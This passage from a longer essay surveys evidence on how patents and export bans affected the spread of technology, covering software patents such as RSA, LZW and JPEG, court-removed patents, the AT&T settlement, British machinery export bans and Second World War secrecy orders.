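Inventors patented software in the United States before the 1980s, although people often assume otherwise. The historian Gerardo Con Díaz describes these early patents in *The Long History of Software Patenting in the United States*, a chapter in the same Hoover Institution volume as Bottomley's on Watt. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, programming a computer largely meant wiring it, and inventors saw nothing odd in patenting the result. When programs became text, lawyers wrote claims for a machine with the "means"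 to carry out certain functions. Such a patent could cover a program while appearing to describe hardware.

IPWatchdog's *The History of Software Patents in the United States* (2014) gives a later date for the first software patent, which it says Martin Goetz applied for in 1965 and received in April 1968. The disagreement is partly over what counts as a software patent, since the older patents described machines. Either way, patents mattered little to the early software trade. *Not All Bad* (Campbell-Kelly, 2005) explains that when companies began selling programs as products in the mid-1960s, they generally could not patent them and relied on secrecy instead. Copyright also applied, but it did little to stop a rival from writing a program that did the same thing.

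The Supreme Court cast doubt on software patents in *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972). It refused a patent on a method of converting numbers from one binary format to another, because the patent would in practice have covered the mathematics itself. In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the Court accepted a patent on a process for moulding rubber in which a computer calculated the curing time. Lawyers then learned to present software as part of a machine or an industrial process.

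Lower courts went further in the 1990s. *A Generation of Software Patents* (Bessen, 2012) reports that after *In re Alappat* (1994), an inventor could patent a new algorithm by adding a trivial physical step. *State Street* (1998) made it easier to patent financial software and business methods. By then the Patent Office was granting about 20,000 software patents a year, some 15% of all patents, according to *An Empirical Look at Software Patents* (Bessen and Hunt, 2004). The paper also reports that courts had almost stopped requiring applicants to explain how their software worked. Applicants did not have to disclose code or even a flow chart, so other programmers could learn little from these patents.

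The Supreme Court reversed direction in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), ruling that carrying out a known idea on a computer does not make the idea patentable. Examiners cited the decision in rejecting 36% of the applications for commercial data processing filed in 2013.

### Three patents and what users did

The RSA method lets two people exchange encrypted messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied for the patent in 1977, received it in 1983 and held it until September 2000. RSA Data Security, which controlled the patent, licensed the method to companies including Microsoft, Lotus and Netscape. Most users therefore got RSA inside other products and paid for it, if at all, in the price of those products.

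Developers of free software could not pay a royalty on every copy, so many switched to other methods or waited for patents to expire. GNU Privacy Guard, a free encryption program whose first full version came out in 1999, used other encryption methods at first and added RSA in September 2000. An American business that wanted to run the free Apache web server with encryption had to buy a licensed version or wait for the RSA patent to expire.

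The inventors of the RSA encryption method published it before applying for a patent, so they could not patent it in most of the world, and programmers in Europe and Australia could use it freely. American restrictions on exports of strong encryption make it harder to isolate the patent's effect by comparing countries. The government relaxed those restrictions in January 2000, only months before the patent expired, so if encryption spread faster after 2000, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

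LZW is a method of compressing data without losing any of it. Unisys owned the American patent, which ran from 1985 to June 2003, and the matching patents in Europe, Japan and Canada expired in 2004. CompuServe, an online service, used LZW in its GIF image format in 1987, apparently unaware of the patent. The format was already popular when Unisys and CompuServe announced in December 1994 that developers of GIF software would need a licence.

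Most commercial developers paid to license the patented compression method used in GIF. Other programmers responded to the patent by designing a replacement, PNG, within two years, using an unpatented method that usually compressed images better. The free graphics library gd stopped producing GIFs in 1999 and resumed in 2004. But most people who ran websites kept using GIF. PNG could not show animations, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer did not handle its transparency properly until 2006. PNG overtook GIF on the web only around 2013, a decade after the American patent expired.

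The third case concerns JPEG, the standard format for photographs since 1992. The standard offers two methods for the last step of compression. Arithmetic coding typically makes files 5 to 7% smaller than the alternative, Huffman coding, but IBM, AT&T and Mitsubishi held patents on it. The Independent JPEG Group, whose free code many other programs used, left arithmetic coding out, and nearly everyone used Huffman coding. The group put it back in 2009, after the main patents had expired, but web browsers and most other programs still could not open the smaller files, so nobody had much reason to create them.

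Here the patents still had an effect after they expired, although arithmetic coding is also slower, and developers might have neglected it anyway for such a small gain. A format is hard to change once millions of programs can read it, so a patent in force when people settle on a standard can have a permanent effect. Watt's patent did not have this lasting effect on mine owners, because they could choose a different design every time they built an engine.

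Encrypted messages and digital pictures both spread quickly while these patents were in force. The patents mainly affected which method people used, and they caused the most trouble for developers who gave their work away. But these are famous cases, and all three involve methods with good substitutes. If a patent had stopped a small company from launching a product, there would probably be no similar record of it.

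### Who obtained software patents

Bessen and Hunt searched the text of American patents and identified 130,650 software patents granted between 1976 and 1999. Of the patents they could match to public companies, 75% went to manufacturers, which employed only 11% of programmers and systems analysts. Software companies other than IBM employed about a third of programmers and obtained 7% of the patents. Makers of computers, electronics and instruments obtained the most. Firms in these industries collect large numbers of patents as bargaining chips. If a rival sues, a firm with many patents can sue back, and the two often settle by licensing their whole portfolios to each other.

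Bessen and Hunt then compared the five-year change in the software share of each firm's patents with the change in its research spending as a percentage of sales. In the 1990s, research spending fell relative to sales at firms whose software share rose, whereas the two should have risen together if patents encourage research.

A rise of 10 percentage points in the software share was associated with an estimated fall in research spending of 0.37% of sales. Firms spent about 3.5% of sales on research on average, so the fall was roughly a tenth of research spending, or $16 billion a year by 1998. The whole effect came from industries that use patents as bargaining chips. Bessen and Hunt found no clear relationship in other industries.

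The economists Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten criticized an early draft of Bessen and Hunt's study. They thought its definition of a software patent was too broad and its sample unrepresentative, and they pointed out that patenting and research affect each other. *A Reply to Hahn and Wallsten* (Bessen and Hunt, 2004) answered the first two objections well. Bessen and Hunt got similar results with a definition based on official patent classes, and they enlarged the sample to cover 91% of the research spending that American public companies reported.

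Their answer to the third objection is weaker. They used each firm's patenting in earlier years to predict its later patenting, so that a sudden change in research plans could not explain both its patenting and its research spending. But a firm's strategy can last for years, so it could still explain both. Bessen and Hunt use IBM to illustrate how patents can replace research. After a new chief executive arrived in 1993, IBM cut research by more than $1 billion, moved towards services and began licensing its patents more aggressively. But it was losing billions of dollars at the time, which could have caused both the cuts and the search for royalties. Bessen and Hunt acknowledge that their method measures correlations rather than causes. The abstract of the 2007 journal version keeps the findings on who obtained patents but omits the one on research spending.

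Josh Lerner and Feng Zhu found the opposite pattern. A court decision in the 1990s, *Lotus v. Borland*, weakened copyright in the menus and commands of software. They found that firms for which such features seemed important obtained more patents than other software firms and slightly increased their research. Bessen objects that these features are seldom a large part of a program, and concedes that neither study can rule out other explanations. The evidence on research spending is therefore inconclusive, but there is much stronger evidence on who obtained patents, and it suggests that most software companies didn't need them. In a 2008 survey that Sampat describes, software start-ups ranked patents as their least effective way of staying ahead of competitors.

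### Entry by new firms

Other people's patents can hurt a firm that has none of its own. In *Entry and Patenting in the Software Industry*, Cockburn and MacGarvie (2010) studied how often firms entered 27 software markets, such as tax preparation and robotics, between 1990 and 2004. The relevant patents in force averaged nearly 2,400 per market and grew by 22% a year. After adjusting for sales growth, the number of existing competitors and how often later patents cited the ones in force, they found that a 10% increase in patents was associated with a 3 to 8% fall in the rate of entry.

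Markets with many patents may differ from others in ways that also discourage newcomers. Cockburn and MacGarvie therefore relied on legal changes that affected different products at different times. Firms could patent software for cash machines and robots after *Diehr*, most other software after new Patent Office guidelines in 1996, and billing or tax software after *State Street*. If patents themselves deter entry, they should deter it more in each market once the courts become more likely to uphold them, and Cockburn and MacGarvie found that they did. The result disappeared when they assigned the legal changes to markets at random.

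The size of the effect is less certain. At the top of Cockburn and MacGarvie's range, a 1% increase in patents goes with a 0.8% fall in entry, so doubling the number of patents would cut entry by about 43%. But the legal changes added only about 0.1 to that 0.8. If patents had no force before the changes and full force afterwards, 0.1 is the true effect of legal exclusivity, and doubling patents would cut entry by only 7%. If the changes merely made fairly strong patents a little stronger, the true effect is larger. Cockburn and MacGarvie say their figures are open to both readings. For young, specialised firms, the legal changes added 0.32 rather than 0.1.

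Cockburn and MacGarvie found that firms with their own patent applications were two to three times as likely to enter a market as firms without them. The advantage shrank to about 45% when they allowed for firms with better technology being more likely both to patent and to enter. It also did not grow when the law became more favourable to software patents, as it should have if the legal right itself had helped firms enter. Patents probably hindered entry more than they helped it, although the figures leave out start-ups that sold or licensed their technology instead of entering.

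The average market in the study still grew from 74 firms in 1994 to 202 in 2004 while patents were multiplying, so patents slowed the growth in the number of sellers but did not stop it. This may not have delayed customers' adoption of software, because an established firm can supply a program to any number of extra customers. Cockburn and MacGarvie (2007), in *Patents, Thickets, and the Financing of Early-Stage Firms*, also found that start-ups in heavily patented markets waited longer for their first venture capital, which could have delayed new products.

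### Firms that lost protection after *Alice*

*Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition* (Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of what happened when the law tightened again. Courts had tested few of the existing patents that *Alice* weakened, so Acikalin and colleagues trained a language model on applications that examiners had rejected because of *Alice* and on others that they had granted. The model rated 111,420 of 642,678 existing patents as likely to fail in court.

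They used these scores to calculate how much each company stood to lose. Their sample contained 1,020 public companies with patents in the affected fields and 2,382 competitors. They compared 2011–2013 with 2015–2017 to see whether outcomes changed more at companies with more to lose. They also separated companies above the median size for their industry from those below it.

Large companies did slightly better after losing protection. Their sales grew faster, they faced fewer infringement suits, and they bought fewer firms, perhaps because they could now copy a small firm's technology without buying it. Small companies did worse. For a typical difference in exposure to the loss (one standard deviation), their market value relative to their assets fell by 11 to 13%, and investment in similar start-ups, relative to the small companies' sales, rose by 66 to 105%. Small companies also used non-disclosure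 agreements more.

Their research spending as a share of sales rose by 56 to 93%. Acikalin and colleagues think these companies were trying to replace the advantage they had lost. The increase is hard to reconcile with the view that companies do research only if they can patent the results, and it fits Bessen and Maskin's argument that patents can reduce research in industries where each invention builds on the last. But a company may do more research out of desperation, and the extra spending may not produce more useful inventions.

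The study has several limitations. The language model classified about 80% of test cases correctly, but two thirds of those cases were granted patents, so a model that approved everything would have scored 67%. Accounting rules also make companies deduct research spending from operating income, so extra research spending may explain part of the fall of 19 to 31 percentage points in small companies' profit margins. These companies are small only by the standards of companies on the stock market. The study counts start-ups as their competitors and does not measure how start-ups fared when their own patents were weakened.

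Acikalin and colleagues conclude that patents are particularly important for small firms competing with large ones. Critics of patents can accept the figures but draw a different conclusion, since the figures show the rise in start-ups and fall in lawsuits that they hoped for. The evidence on the spread of technology is mixed. Weaker patents let more firms offer similar products, which should help adoption, but the shift towards secrecy may make it harder for engineers elsewhere to learn how the products work.

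### Why software's overall spread settles little

The growth in software spending doesn't show whether patents helped or hurt the industry. Bessen and Hunt report that American spending on software rose by 16% a year in the 1980s, when software patents were still fairly uncommon, and by 11% a year in the 1990s, when they multiplied. Critics of patents could cite the slowdown and defenders the continued growth, but growth rates usually fall as an industry gets bigger, and computer prices, the arrival of the internet and the state of the economy also affected how much software people bought.

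Software also spreads more easily than engines and lamps because copying a program costs almost nothing. A mine owner who wanted a Watt engine had to pay for iron, masonry and months of skilled work, even if he ignored the patent. Once a company has written a program, it can supply the whole world within weeks, and people who don't want to pay can often copy it illegally. A patent royalty of a few per cent therefore makes little difference to adoption.

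Copyright also protects software by forbidding people to copy a program's code, and most companies keep their source code secret. When a program was too expensive for a business, the reason was usually that copyright let the seller charge a high price. Abolishing patents would have left that price mostly unchanged, so countries with weak software patents did not necessarily have cheaper software.

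Many programmers also gave up most of their exclusive rights voluntarily. The Linux operating system and the Apache web server spread through licences that let anyone copy and change the code. Earlier, AT&T had licensed Unix cheaply to universities, partly because a 1956 antitrust settlement kept it out of the computer business. Open licences made software spread faster than one would expect from patent law alone, but they bound only the people who had written the code. Outside patent owners could still demand royalties, as the owner of the patent on LZW compression did from developers of free image software.

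## Statistical studies of patents removed by courts and governments

Courts and governments have sometimes ended some patents while leaving similar ones in force. If the reason for ending them had nothing to do with the technology's prospects, the surviving patents can serve as a comparison group, which the histories of Watt and Edison lack. Economists call this a natural experiment.

The reason a patent was removed matters because owners defend their most promising patents hardest. If those patents survive in court and inventors keep building on them, a simple comparison with the patents that were struck down could suggest that losing a patent reduces later work, even if it increases it.

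Most of these studies measure follow-on innovation by counting later patents that cite the original one. The count continues after a patent ends because applicants for an American patent must disclose the relevant earlier inventions they know of, even if the patents on those inventions are no longer valid. The count excludes improvements that nobody patented and includes some citations that patent examiners added.

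### Randomly assigned judges

*Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) studied 1,357 rulings between 1983 and 2008 by the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals. The court struck down at least part of the patent in 39% of them. Most of the rulings affected one patent at a time, whereas *Alice* weakened thousands of software patents at once.

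A computer assigns three judges to each case at random, and the majority decides. The share of patents that a judge voted against ranged from 24% to 76%. If three judges each vote against a patent with probability p, and vote independently, the panel strikes it down with probability 3p² − 2p³. That is 22% when p is 0.3 and 50% when p is 0.5. The random assignment therefore affects whether a patent survives but is unrelated to how promising the technology is.

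An invented example shows how the draw of panels can be used to estimate the effect of losing a patent. Suppose lenient panels strike down 30% of patents and strict panels 50%. Patents later receive an average of 11.5 citations if they went before a lenient panel and 12.5 if they went before a strict one. For every 100 patents, strict panels therefore strike down 20 more, and the total number of citations is 100 higher. Those 20 patents must account for the whole difference, which is an average of five extra citations each. If a surviving patent receives ten citations, losing protection raises the number by 50%.

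Galasso and Schankerman found about the same. A simple comparison showed no clear difference between patents that the court struck down and patents that survived. When they used the random assignment of judges to isolate the effect of the ruling, they estimated that striking down a patent raised citations by other inventors by about 50% over the next five years, with a margin of error from roughly 3% to 121%. A less precise version put the increase above 200%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

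The timing suggests that the patents had been blocking other inventors. Citations did not rise clearly until the third year after a ruling, about when one would expect if inventors were starting new projects, whereas publicity from the case would have raised them sooner. Rulings on patents more than fifteen years old, which had little time left to block anyone, had no clear effect. Some inventors may have switched from similar patents to the one that had become free, but Galasso and Schankerman estimate that this explains only about a fifth of the increase in citations.

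The effect differed greatly between fields. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Field | Estimated change in citations | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | −3% | −39% to +56% |
| Mechanical | +19% | −24% to +87% |
| Drugs | +26% | −20% to +97% |
| Computers and communications | +178% | +59% to +387% |
| Electronics | +203% | +73% to +429% |
| Medical instruments and biotechnology | +320% | +127% to +676% |

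Galasso and Schankerman conclude that patents block later work in the table's last three fields but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because the ranges for those three fields all include the 50% average. The first claim is also doubtful for electronics, because Galasso and Schankerman found no clear effect when they analysed electronics patents separately. The table's estimates are based instead on whether each field's products combine many patented parts and how many owners hold the patents.

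They also studied two fields using measures other than citations. After the court struck down a patent on a medical instrument, companies sought regulatory approval for more new devices of the same kind. The number of clinical trials related to a drug did not clearly change after the court struck down its patent.

A patent could also have no overall effect because it helps some follow-on work and blocks the rest. In Galasso and Schankerman's model, two firms could each spend £90 on an improvement worth £100, but only one of them can patent it. If both try, each earns £50 on average, which is less than it spent. Without a patent on the original invention, each firm tries only 20% of the time, and the improvement gets made 36% of the time. The owner of a patent on the original invention could license just one firm, which would go ahead if the fee was below £10. But the owner may set the fee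 too high, as in Bessen and Maskin's model, and then neither firm makes the improvement.

Licensing seems to fail mainly when a large firm owns the patent and a small firm wants to build on it. Galasso and Schankerman found that when the court struck down a patent belonging to a firm with more than 102 recent patents, citations from firms with fewer than five rose by about 520%. They found no clear effect for any other combination of firm sizes. A small firm has few patents to offer in exchange for a license, which fits Cockburn and MacGarvie's finding that firms without patents were less likely to enter software markets.

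### AT&T's patents

A single legal settlement made far more patents free to use. In 1949 the American government sued AT&T, the national telephone company, for monopolising telephone equipment. The settlement of January 1956 required AT&T to license all its existing patents free of charge and kept it out of the computer business. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) count 7,820 of these patents in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Most came from AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, and 58% had their main use outside telecommunications. The settlement covered that 58% only because AT&T owned them, so officials probably did not choose them for their prospects.

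Watzinger and colleagues matched 4,533 of the AT&T patents to about 70,000 others from the same year and technical class that had received the same number of citations by 1949. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954. The AT&T patents began to receive more citations in 1955, when companies could already expect the settlement, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

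Over that period, free licensing raised other companies' citations of AT&T patents by 17%. Because most patents receive few citations, the increase was only about one citation a year for every fifty patents. Citations from young, small companies and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those from everyone else by about 6%. AT&T had previously charged 1 to 6% of a product's price, with lower rates for companies that licensed their own patents in return, a discount that start-ups without patents could not get.

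Invention did not increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Watzinger and colleagues kept this finding in the version they published in 2020. AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from its own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could now copy AT&T's designs but had almost nobody to sell to. An owner who controls the customers can evidently keep competitors out after losing its patents.

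Watzinger and colleagues also looked for a lasting effect on American invention. In narrow technical categories that contained a freed AT&T patent, patenting by other companies rose by about 25% relative to similar categories. But the increase began in 1953, before anyone could have known the terms of the settlement, so something else must explain part of it. They suggest the transistor, which AT&T had already started licensing, as a cause, although the increase remains when they leave out computer patents.

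### Licensing the transistor

Of these cases, the transistor is the most similar to steam and electricity. Bell Labs invented this electronic switch and amplifier in 1947. In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021) treat it as a general-purpose technology and ask whether patents slowed its spread. In 1952, while the antitrust case was still open, AT&T offered every company the same licence for a $25,000 advance on royalties. It also ran a nine-day course on how transistors worked and how to make them. More than 30 companies bought licences. One early licensee was Sony, then a struggling young firm, which sold over 1.5 million pocket radios.

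Nagler and colleagues found that many more inventors built on the transistor patents after licensing began, especially in other fields of technology. Watzinger and colleagues had estimated that citations to these patents rose by 52%, about four times the effect of the 1956 settlement on AT&T's other patents. A blocking patent on a general-purpose technology may therefore do more harm than most, because it holds back inventors in many industries.

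Both groups found that cutting the royalty further had little effect. Nagler and colleagues conclude that permission and training mattered more than the royalty rate. However, AT&T had already reduced the royalty to 2% of the transistor's price by 1953, so removing the rest saved licensees very little. Boulton and Watt charged much more, a third of the fuel savings.

The 52% figure is less reliable than the 17% for AT&T's patents as a whole, because patents comparable to the transistor's are hard to find. Watzinger and colleagues warn against taking its size at face value. Nagler and colleagues tried a second method, comparing citations to the same patent from fields that licensing affected differently, and got similar results. But AT&T chose to license the transistor, and some of its engineers hoped that outsiders would improve it. Many inventors might have worked on such a promising device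 even on less generous terms.

Because of the course, the increase in follow-on work is hard to attribute to the licences alone. Companies that attended increased their follow-on work most relative to their usual patenting, as one would expect if AT&T's engineers taught them things that the patents left out. But most of the additional inventions came from people who had not attended, so legal permission probably mattered too.

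### German patents after the First World War

The American government confiscated 4,706 German-owned American patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*. The government's reason was the war, which had little to do with the patents' technical prospects. It licensed 1,246 of them to American firms, mostly between 1919 and 1922. The licences were open to any genuine American applicant on equal terms, for a royalty.

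*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) uses nearly 130,000 chemical inventions to compare fields where the government licensed German patents with fields where it did not. Licensing raised invention by Americans by about 20%. The comparison removes the effect of anything that helped all American chemical firms equally, such as the loss of German competition during the war. It does not fully correct for the possibility that firms wanted licences mainly in fields where they already expected to do well.

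Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that licensing German inventors' American patents was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany, even though losing the patents could have led the inventors to abandon those fields. This finding supports a single seizure in an emergency more strongly than it supports routine seizures. German firms could regard the confiscation as a consequence of losing a war, and would have had more reason to cut their research if they had expected it to happen again.

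### Gene patents and gene databases

In a summary of his work with Heidi Williams, Sampat reports that patents on human genes, by contrast, had no strong effect, good or bad, on later scientific papers, diagnostic tests or clinical trials. The two researchers compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used differences in leniency between patent examiners, much as Galasso and Schankerman used differences between judges.

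Williams had earlier found large declines in research on genes sequenced by a company called Celera, which controlled the sequences through its own database rather than through patents. Galasso and Schankerman put the reduction in follow-on work at roughly 20 to 40%. Sampat suggests that access explains why Celera's control held back research more than gene patents did. Scientists can read the sequence in a gene patent without asking anyone, but they needed Celera's permission to use its database.

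Many scientists also ignore patents, so the patents do not slow their work unless someone enforces them. Sampat describes a survey of academic biomedical researchers in which few said that patents on research tools had restricted their work, and most did not know whether such patents existed.

The results can also change with the sample. Fiona Murray and Scott Stern followed 340 articles published in the journal *Nature Biotechnology* between 1997 and 1999, about half of which described inventions that later received patents. Other scientists cited an article about 10% less after its patent was granted. When Murray, Stern and a colleague added a second journal and articles published up to 2005, the overall effect on citations was positive.

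Sampat concludes that most studies of the life sciences rule out a strong negative effect of patents on later research, but Galasso and Schankerman got their largest estimate in a category that includes biotechnology. One likely reason for the difference is that they studied patents whose owners had thought them worth defending all the way to an appeal court, while most gene patents never reach any court.

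### From citations to years of delay

Court cases cover a very selective sample of patents. Of the 1.8 million patents granted in the United States between 1980 and 1999, only 877, or about one in 2,000, reached the Federal Circuit in a dispute over validity. Galasso and Schankerman acknowledge that these patents were more likely than most to hold back other inventors. The 17% figure from AT&T's patents is probably a better guide to the effect of an ordinary patent held by a dominant firm, while the 50% figure probably applies better to a valuable patent that someone is willing to fight over.

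These percentages can give a rough estimate of the delay, assuming that every citing patent is an equal step forward and that a patent slows those steps at a constant rate for twenty years. If removing the patent would speed them up by 17%, the improvements made to the invention in those twenty years would have taken about 17 years without it, a delay of about three years. If removing it would speed them up by 50%, the same improvements would have taken about 13 years, a delay of about seven. The field as a whole would usually lose less time, because some inventors would work on alternatives that the patent did not cover.

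Changes in national patent laws provide some evidence about the incentive to invent, which studies of removed patents do not measure. Josh Lerner examined such changes in 60 countries between 1850 and 1999. Sampat reports that Lerner found no increase in invention after countries strengthened their patents, as measured by the number of patents their inventors took out in Britain. Sampat adds that governments do not choose the timing of such reforms at random, and that Lerner could not separately examine industries such as drugs, where patents matter most.

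### How patents speed the launch of new drugs

None of the studies above measures how many people used an invention. Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman come closer in *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (2016), which covers the launch dates of 642 drugs in 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. New drugs reached the market sooner in countries with longer and broader patent protection, and later in countries that controlled prices. Countries expecting a profitable drug market may choose stronger patent laws, but the results generally held when the economists allowed for this.

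Selling a drug in another country has costs of its own. Suppose a company must spend $10 million to get a drug approved there and teach doctors to use it, and sales bring in $3 million a year until copies appear. With ten years of protection, the company can expect $30 million and will launch the drug. If it expects copies after two years, sales would bring in only $6 million, so it stays away or waits until launching becomes cheaper. Kitch made the same argument about the first seller of a dairy-barn washing system.

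A patent can therefore bring a drug to a country sooner and also block a rival laboratory's improvement, if the laboratory and the patent holder cannot agree on a licence. Patents should do most to speed a product's spread where someone has to spend heavily in each new market before anyone can use it. They should do little for something like a compression method, which programmers anywhere can use as soon as they have read about it.

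An earlier launch also doesn't guarantee that more patients get the drug. If the patent keeps the price high, a country's pharmacies may stock the drug years earlier while most people who need it still cannot afford it.

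## Past government bans on exporting machines and knowledge

Patent owners usually want customers, so patents are a poor guide to whether a government can keep a technology from certain people altogether. Three episodes give more direct evidence: Britain's bans on exporting machinery and skilled workers, American secrecy orders on inventions in the Second World War, and American limits on exporting encryption in the 1990s.

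### What Britain banned

In 1696 Parliament banned the export of machines for making silk stockings. In 1719 it made recruiting British craftsmen for work abroad a crime. The financier John Law had recently taken 200 to 300 people to France, including wives and apprentices (Bensimon, *Artisans Abroad*, 2023). *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists later Acts, most of them passed between 1750 and 1786, that covered other textile machinery, metalworking tools, and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods.

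Recruiting craftsmen to work abroad carried a £500 fine and a year in prison. Exporting machinery carried a £200 fine, a year in prison and the loss of the machine. Craftsmen who emigrated could lose their nationality and property.

Britain's ban on exporting machinery mainly affected textiles, and steam engines were largely exempt. The Board of Trade, which handled exemptions, let Boulton and Watt export engines regularly even while Britain was at war with France. In 1826 Joseph Hume, an MP who campaigned for repeal, pointed out in Parliament that the law permitted their export (Hansard). The machinery ban therefore cannot explain why other countries adopted steam later than Britain, although the ban on emigration may have discouraged some of the men who knew how to build and run the engines from leaving.

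Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 but kept most of the restrictions on machinery. Exporters could apply to the Board of Trade for a licence. Its president, William Huskisson, said in an 1826 debate recorded in Hansard that he approved bulky machines containing a lot of raw material and refused modern ones whose value lay mostly in their design. Exporters made 2,098 applications between 1825 and 1843, and the Board refused about 10% of them. Some exporters probably didn't apply for machines they expected the Board to refuse, so the refusal rate understates how strict the policy was. Parliament ended the restrictions in August 1843.

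### Enforcement and smuggling

Officials found it easier to stop recruiters than emigrants. In 1798 and 1799 they prosecuted the French businessman Lieven Bauwens, whom they accused of telling British workers they were going to Hamburg when he meant to take them to France. The historian J. R. Harris concluded that these laws had some effect, since several French industrial spies were plainly afraid of arrest. But a port officer had no reliable way to tell a skilled spinner from a labourer, and about 100,000 people left Ulster alone for the United States between 1783 and 1812. The law also discouraged emigrants from returning, because they risked prosecution.

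Smugglers took machines apart, hid the pieces in other packages and sent them across the Channel with fishermen. They could insure against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article. In 1824 they reportedly charged 15 to 20% of a machine's value to take it to northern France. For a buyer who could find a smuggler, the ban worked much like an export tax at that rate. According to Hansard, Hume told the Commons in 1825 that France charged a 35% duty on legally exported English machinery but readily admitted a machine if the importer swore that it was smuggled. If France charged no duty on smuggled machines, they could cost a French buyer less than legal ones.

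Customs officers told parliamentary committees in 1824 and 1841 that the law did not work. William Gladstone, the president of the Board of Trade, introduced the bill to repeal it. He argued in the 1843 debate (Hansard, *House Of Commons*) that customs officers could enforce the law only by searching every parcel that left the country, at an expense the public would never accept. An opponent of the bill replied that Parliament could instead make manufacturers report every machine they built. Jeremy found that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the ingenuity of the officials in charge.

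This evidence probably makes the law look weaker than it was. Court files and factory histories record the smugglers and emigrants, but not the craftsmen who stayed in Lancashire because they were afraid of prison.

### Machines and the people who could run them

Foreign manufacturers needed skilled workers at least as much as machines. Jeremy's *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry* finds that the spread of cotton technology between Britain, France and the United States depended heavily on migrant craftsmen. Harris traced about 1,000 British craftsmen and manufacturers who moved to France between 1710 and 1800. John Holker, a Lancashire man who settled in Rouen in 1751, illegally brought over workers and some machinery. He later introduced France to two of the main British cotton-spinning machines, the spinning jenny and the water frame.

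The French ironmaster Georges Dufaud could see British ironmaking technology but couldn't operate it. In 1817 the owners of a large Welsh ironworks showed him every stage of production. From 1820, four years before Parliament lifted the ban on emigration, he brought in about fifty British workers, mostly puddlers, who refined iron by hand in a furnace. He had to pay them far more than they would have earned in Wales. Dufaud later told a French government inquiry that his French workers burned more fuel and wasted more iron. He had hired them at 22 to 25, and thought that only people who grew up with the work would match the British.

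After 1824 British policy was inconsistent, because a craftsman could emigrate freely but could not take his machine. Hume thought it made more sense to export the machines and keep the workers. Part of the disagreement was about where the technology lay. Hume drew on the experience of London engineers, who expected that new machine tools would soon let Paris workshops build machines as good as Britain's. In Manchester, building a machine took several specialised trades, so a few emigrants seemed less of a threat.

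### How quickly the technology spread

Britain's closest rivals in cotton, France and the United States, got its new spinning machines within about two decades. Richard Arkwright patented the water frame in 1769, and Holker introduced it to France no later than 1786, the year he died. Samuel Slater, who had learned the business in an English mill, had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. France and the United States were the leading cotton producers after Britain from 1790 to 1830, when the industry grew fastest. In Belgium, the Lancashire mechanic William Cockerill opened a workshop in 1807 that built machines for carding and spinning wool.

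The bans caused only part of the delay these dates show. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy attributes the timing around Philadelphia to market forces, technical constraints and deliberate efforts to help or hinder the transfer. A country with cheap labour or expensive coal also had less reason to copy British machinery.

War was probably a bigger obstacle to the spread of British technology than the export and emigration laws were. John Heathcoat patented a lace-making machine in 1809, and three Nottingham lacemakers reputedly smuggled one to Calais in 1816, the year after Britain and France made peace. By the 1830s, Calais was competing with Nottingham. French ironmaking was perhaps 35 years behind Britain's in 1817, but Dufaud needed only a few years of peace to start catching up. Both transfers happened while the laws were still in force.

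Gladstone argued that the machinery ban had little effect by 1843. He estimated that foreign manufacturers would save 5 to 10% on machinery if they could buy it legally from Britain. Supporters of the ban put the value of machinery at no more than 5% of the value of the goods it produced. On these figures, the ban added at most 0.5% (10% of 5%) to a foreign manufacturer's costs. Gladstone said that earlier, when foreigners depended on smuggled machines, they had paid 50% more for machinery than British manufacturers. On the same assumption, that would have added 2.5% to the cost of their goods.

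The calculation leaves out the quality of the machines. Gladstone himself described a new factory that opened in Bolton during a depression because it had slightly better machinery, while factories with machines only a little older had to close. If small improvements mattered so much, a foreign mill that got each improvement a few years late was at a greater disadvantage than the price of its machines suggests.

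Britain also lost business because of the ban. Belgian exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, a boom year, and averaged £146,000 over five years. An Italian buyer told Gladstone that he had sent his orders to Belgium only because he couldn't legally buy from Britain. Belgian machine makers complained to their government that British firms were taking their customers as the Board of Trade granted more licences, so the ban had evidently been protecting them.

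### American secrecy orders in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress authorised the US Patent Office to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. A secrecy order suspended the patent application, so the inventor could neither talk about the invention nor stop anyone else from using it. Violators risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors could not appeal the order, but they could offer their work to the government and seek payment later.

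*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) estimates that the Patent Office issued about 11,200 of these orders, or one for every 25 patent applications. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, the orders covered 45% of those in cryptography and 38% in radar. The Patent Office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 stayed in force, mostly on nuclear technology.

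Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, and later patents cited these about one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same kind and year. A simple comparison would therefore hide the harm done by secrecy. Gross instead used differences in how long inventions were kept secret. Secrecy ended at the same time for the inventions he studied, so one from 1940 could remain secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. He measured how often later patents cited secret inventions compared with others from the same field and year, then tested whether this relative citation rate was lower for secret inventions from early in the war. He could identify 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents mostly stayed secret after 1945.

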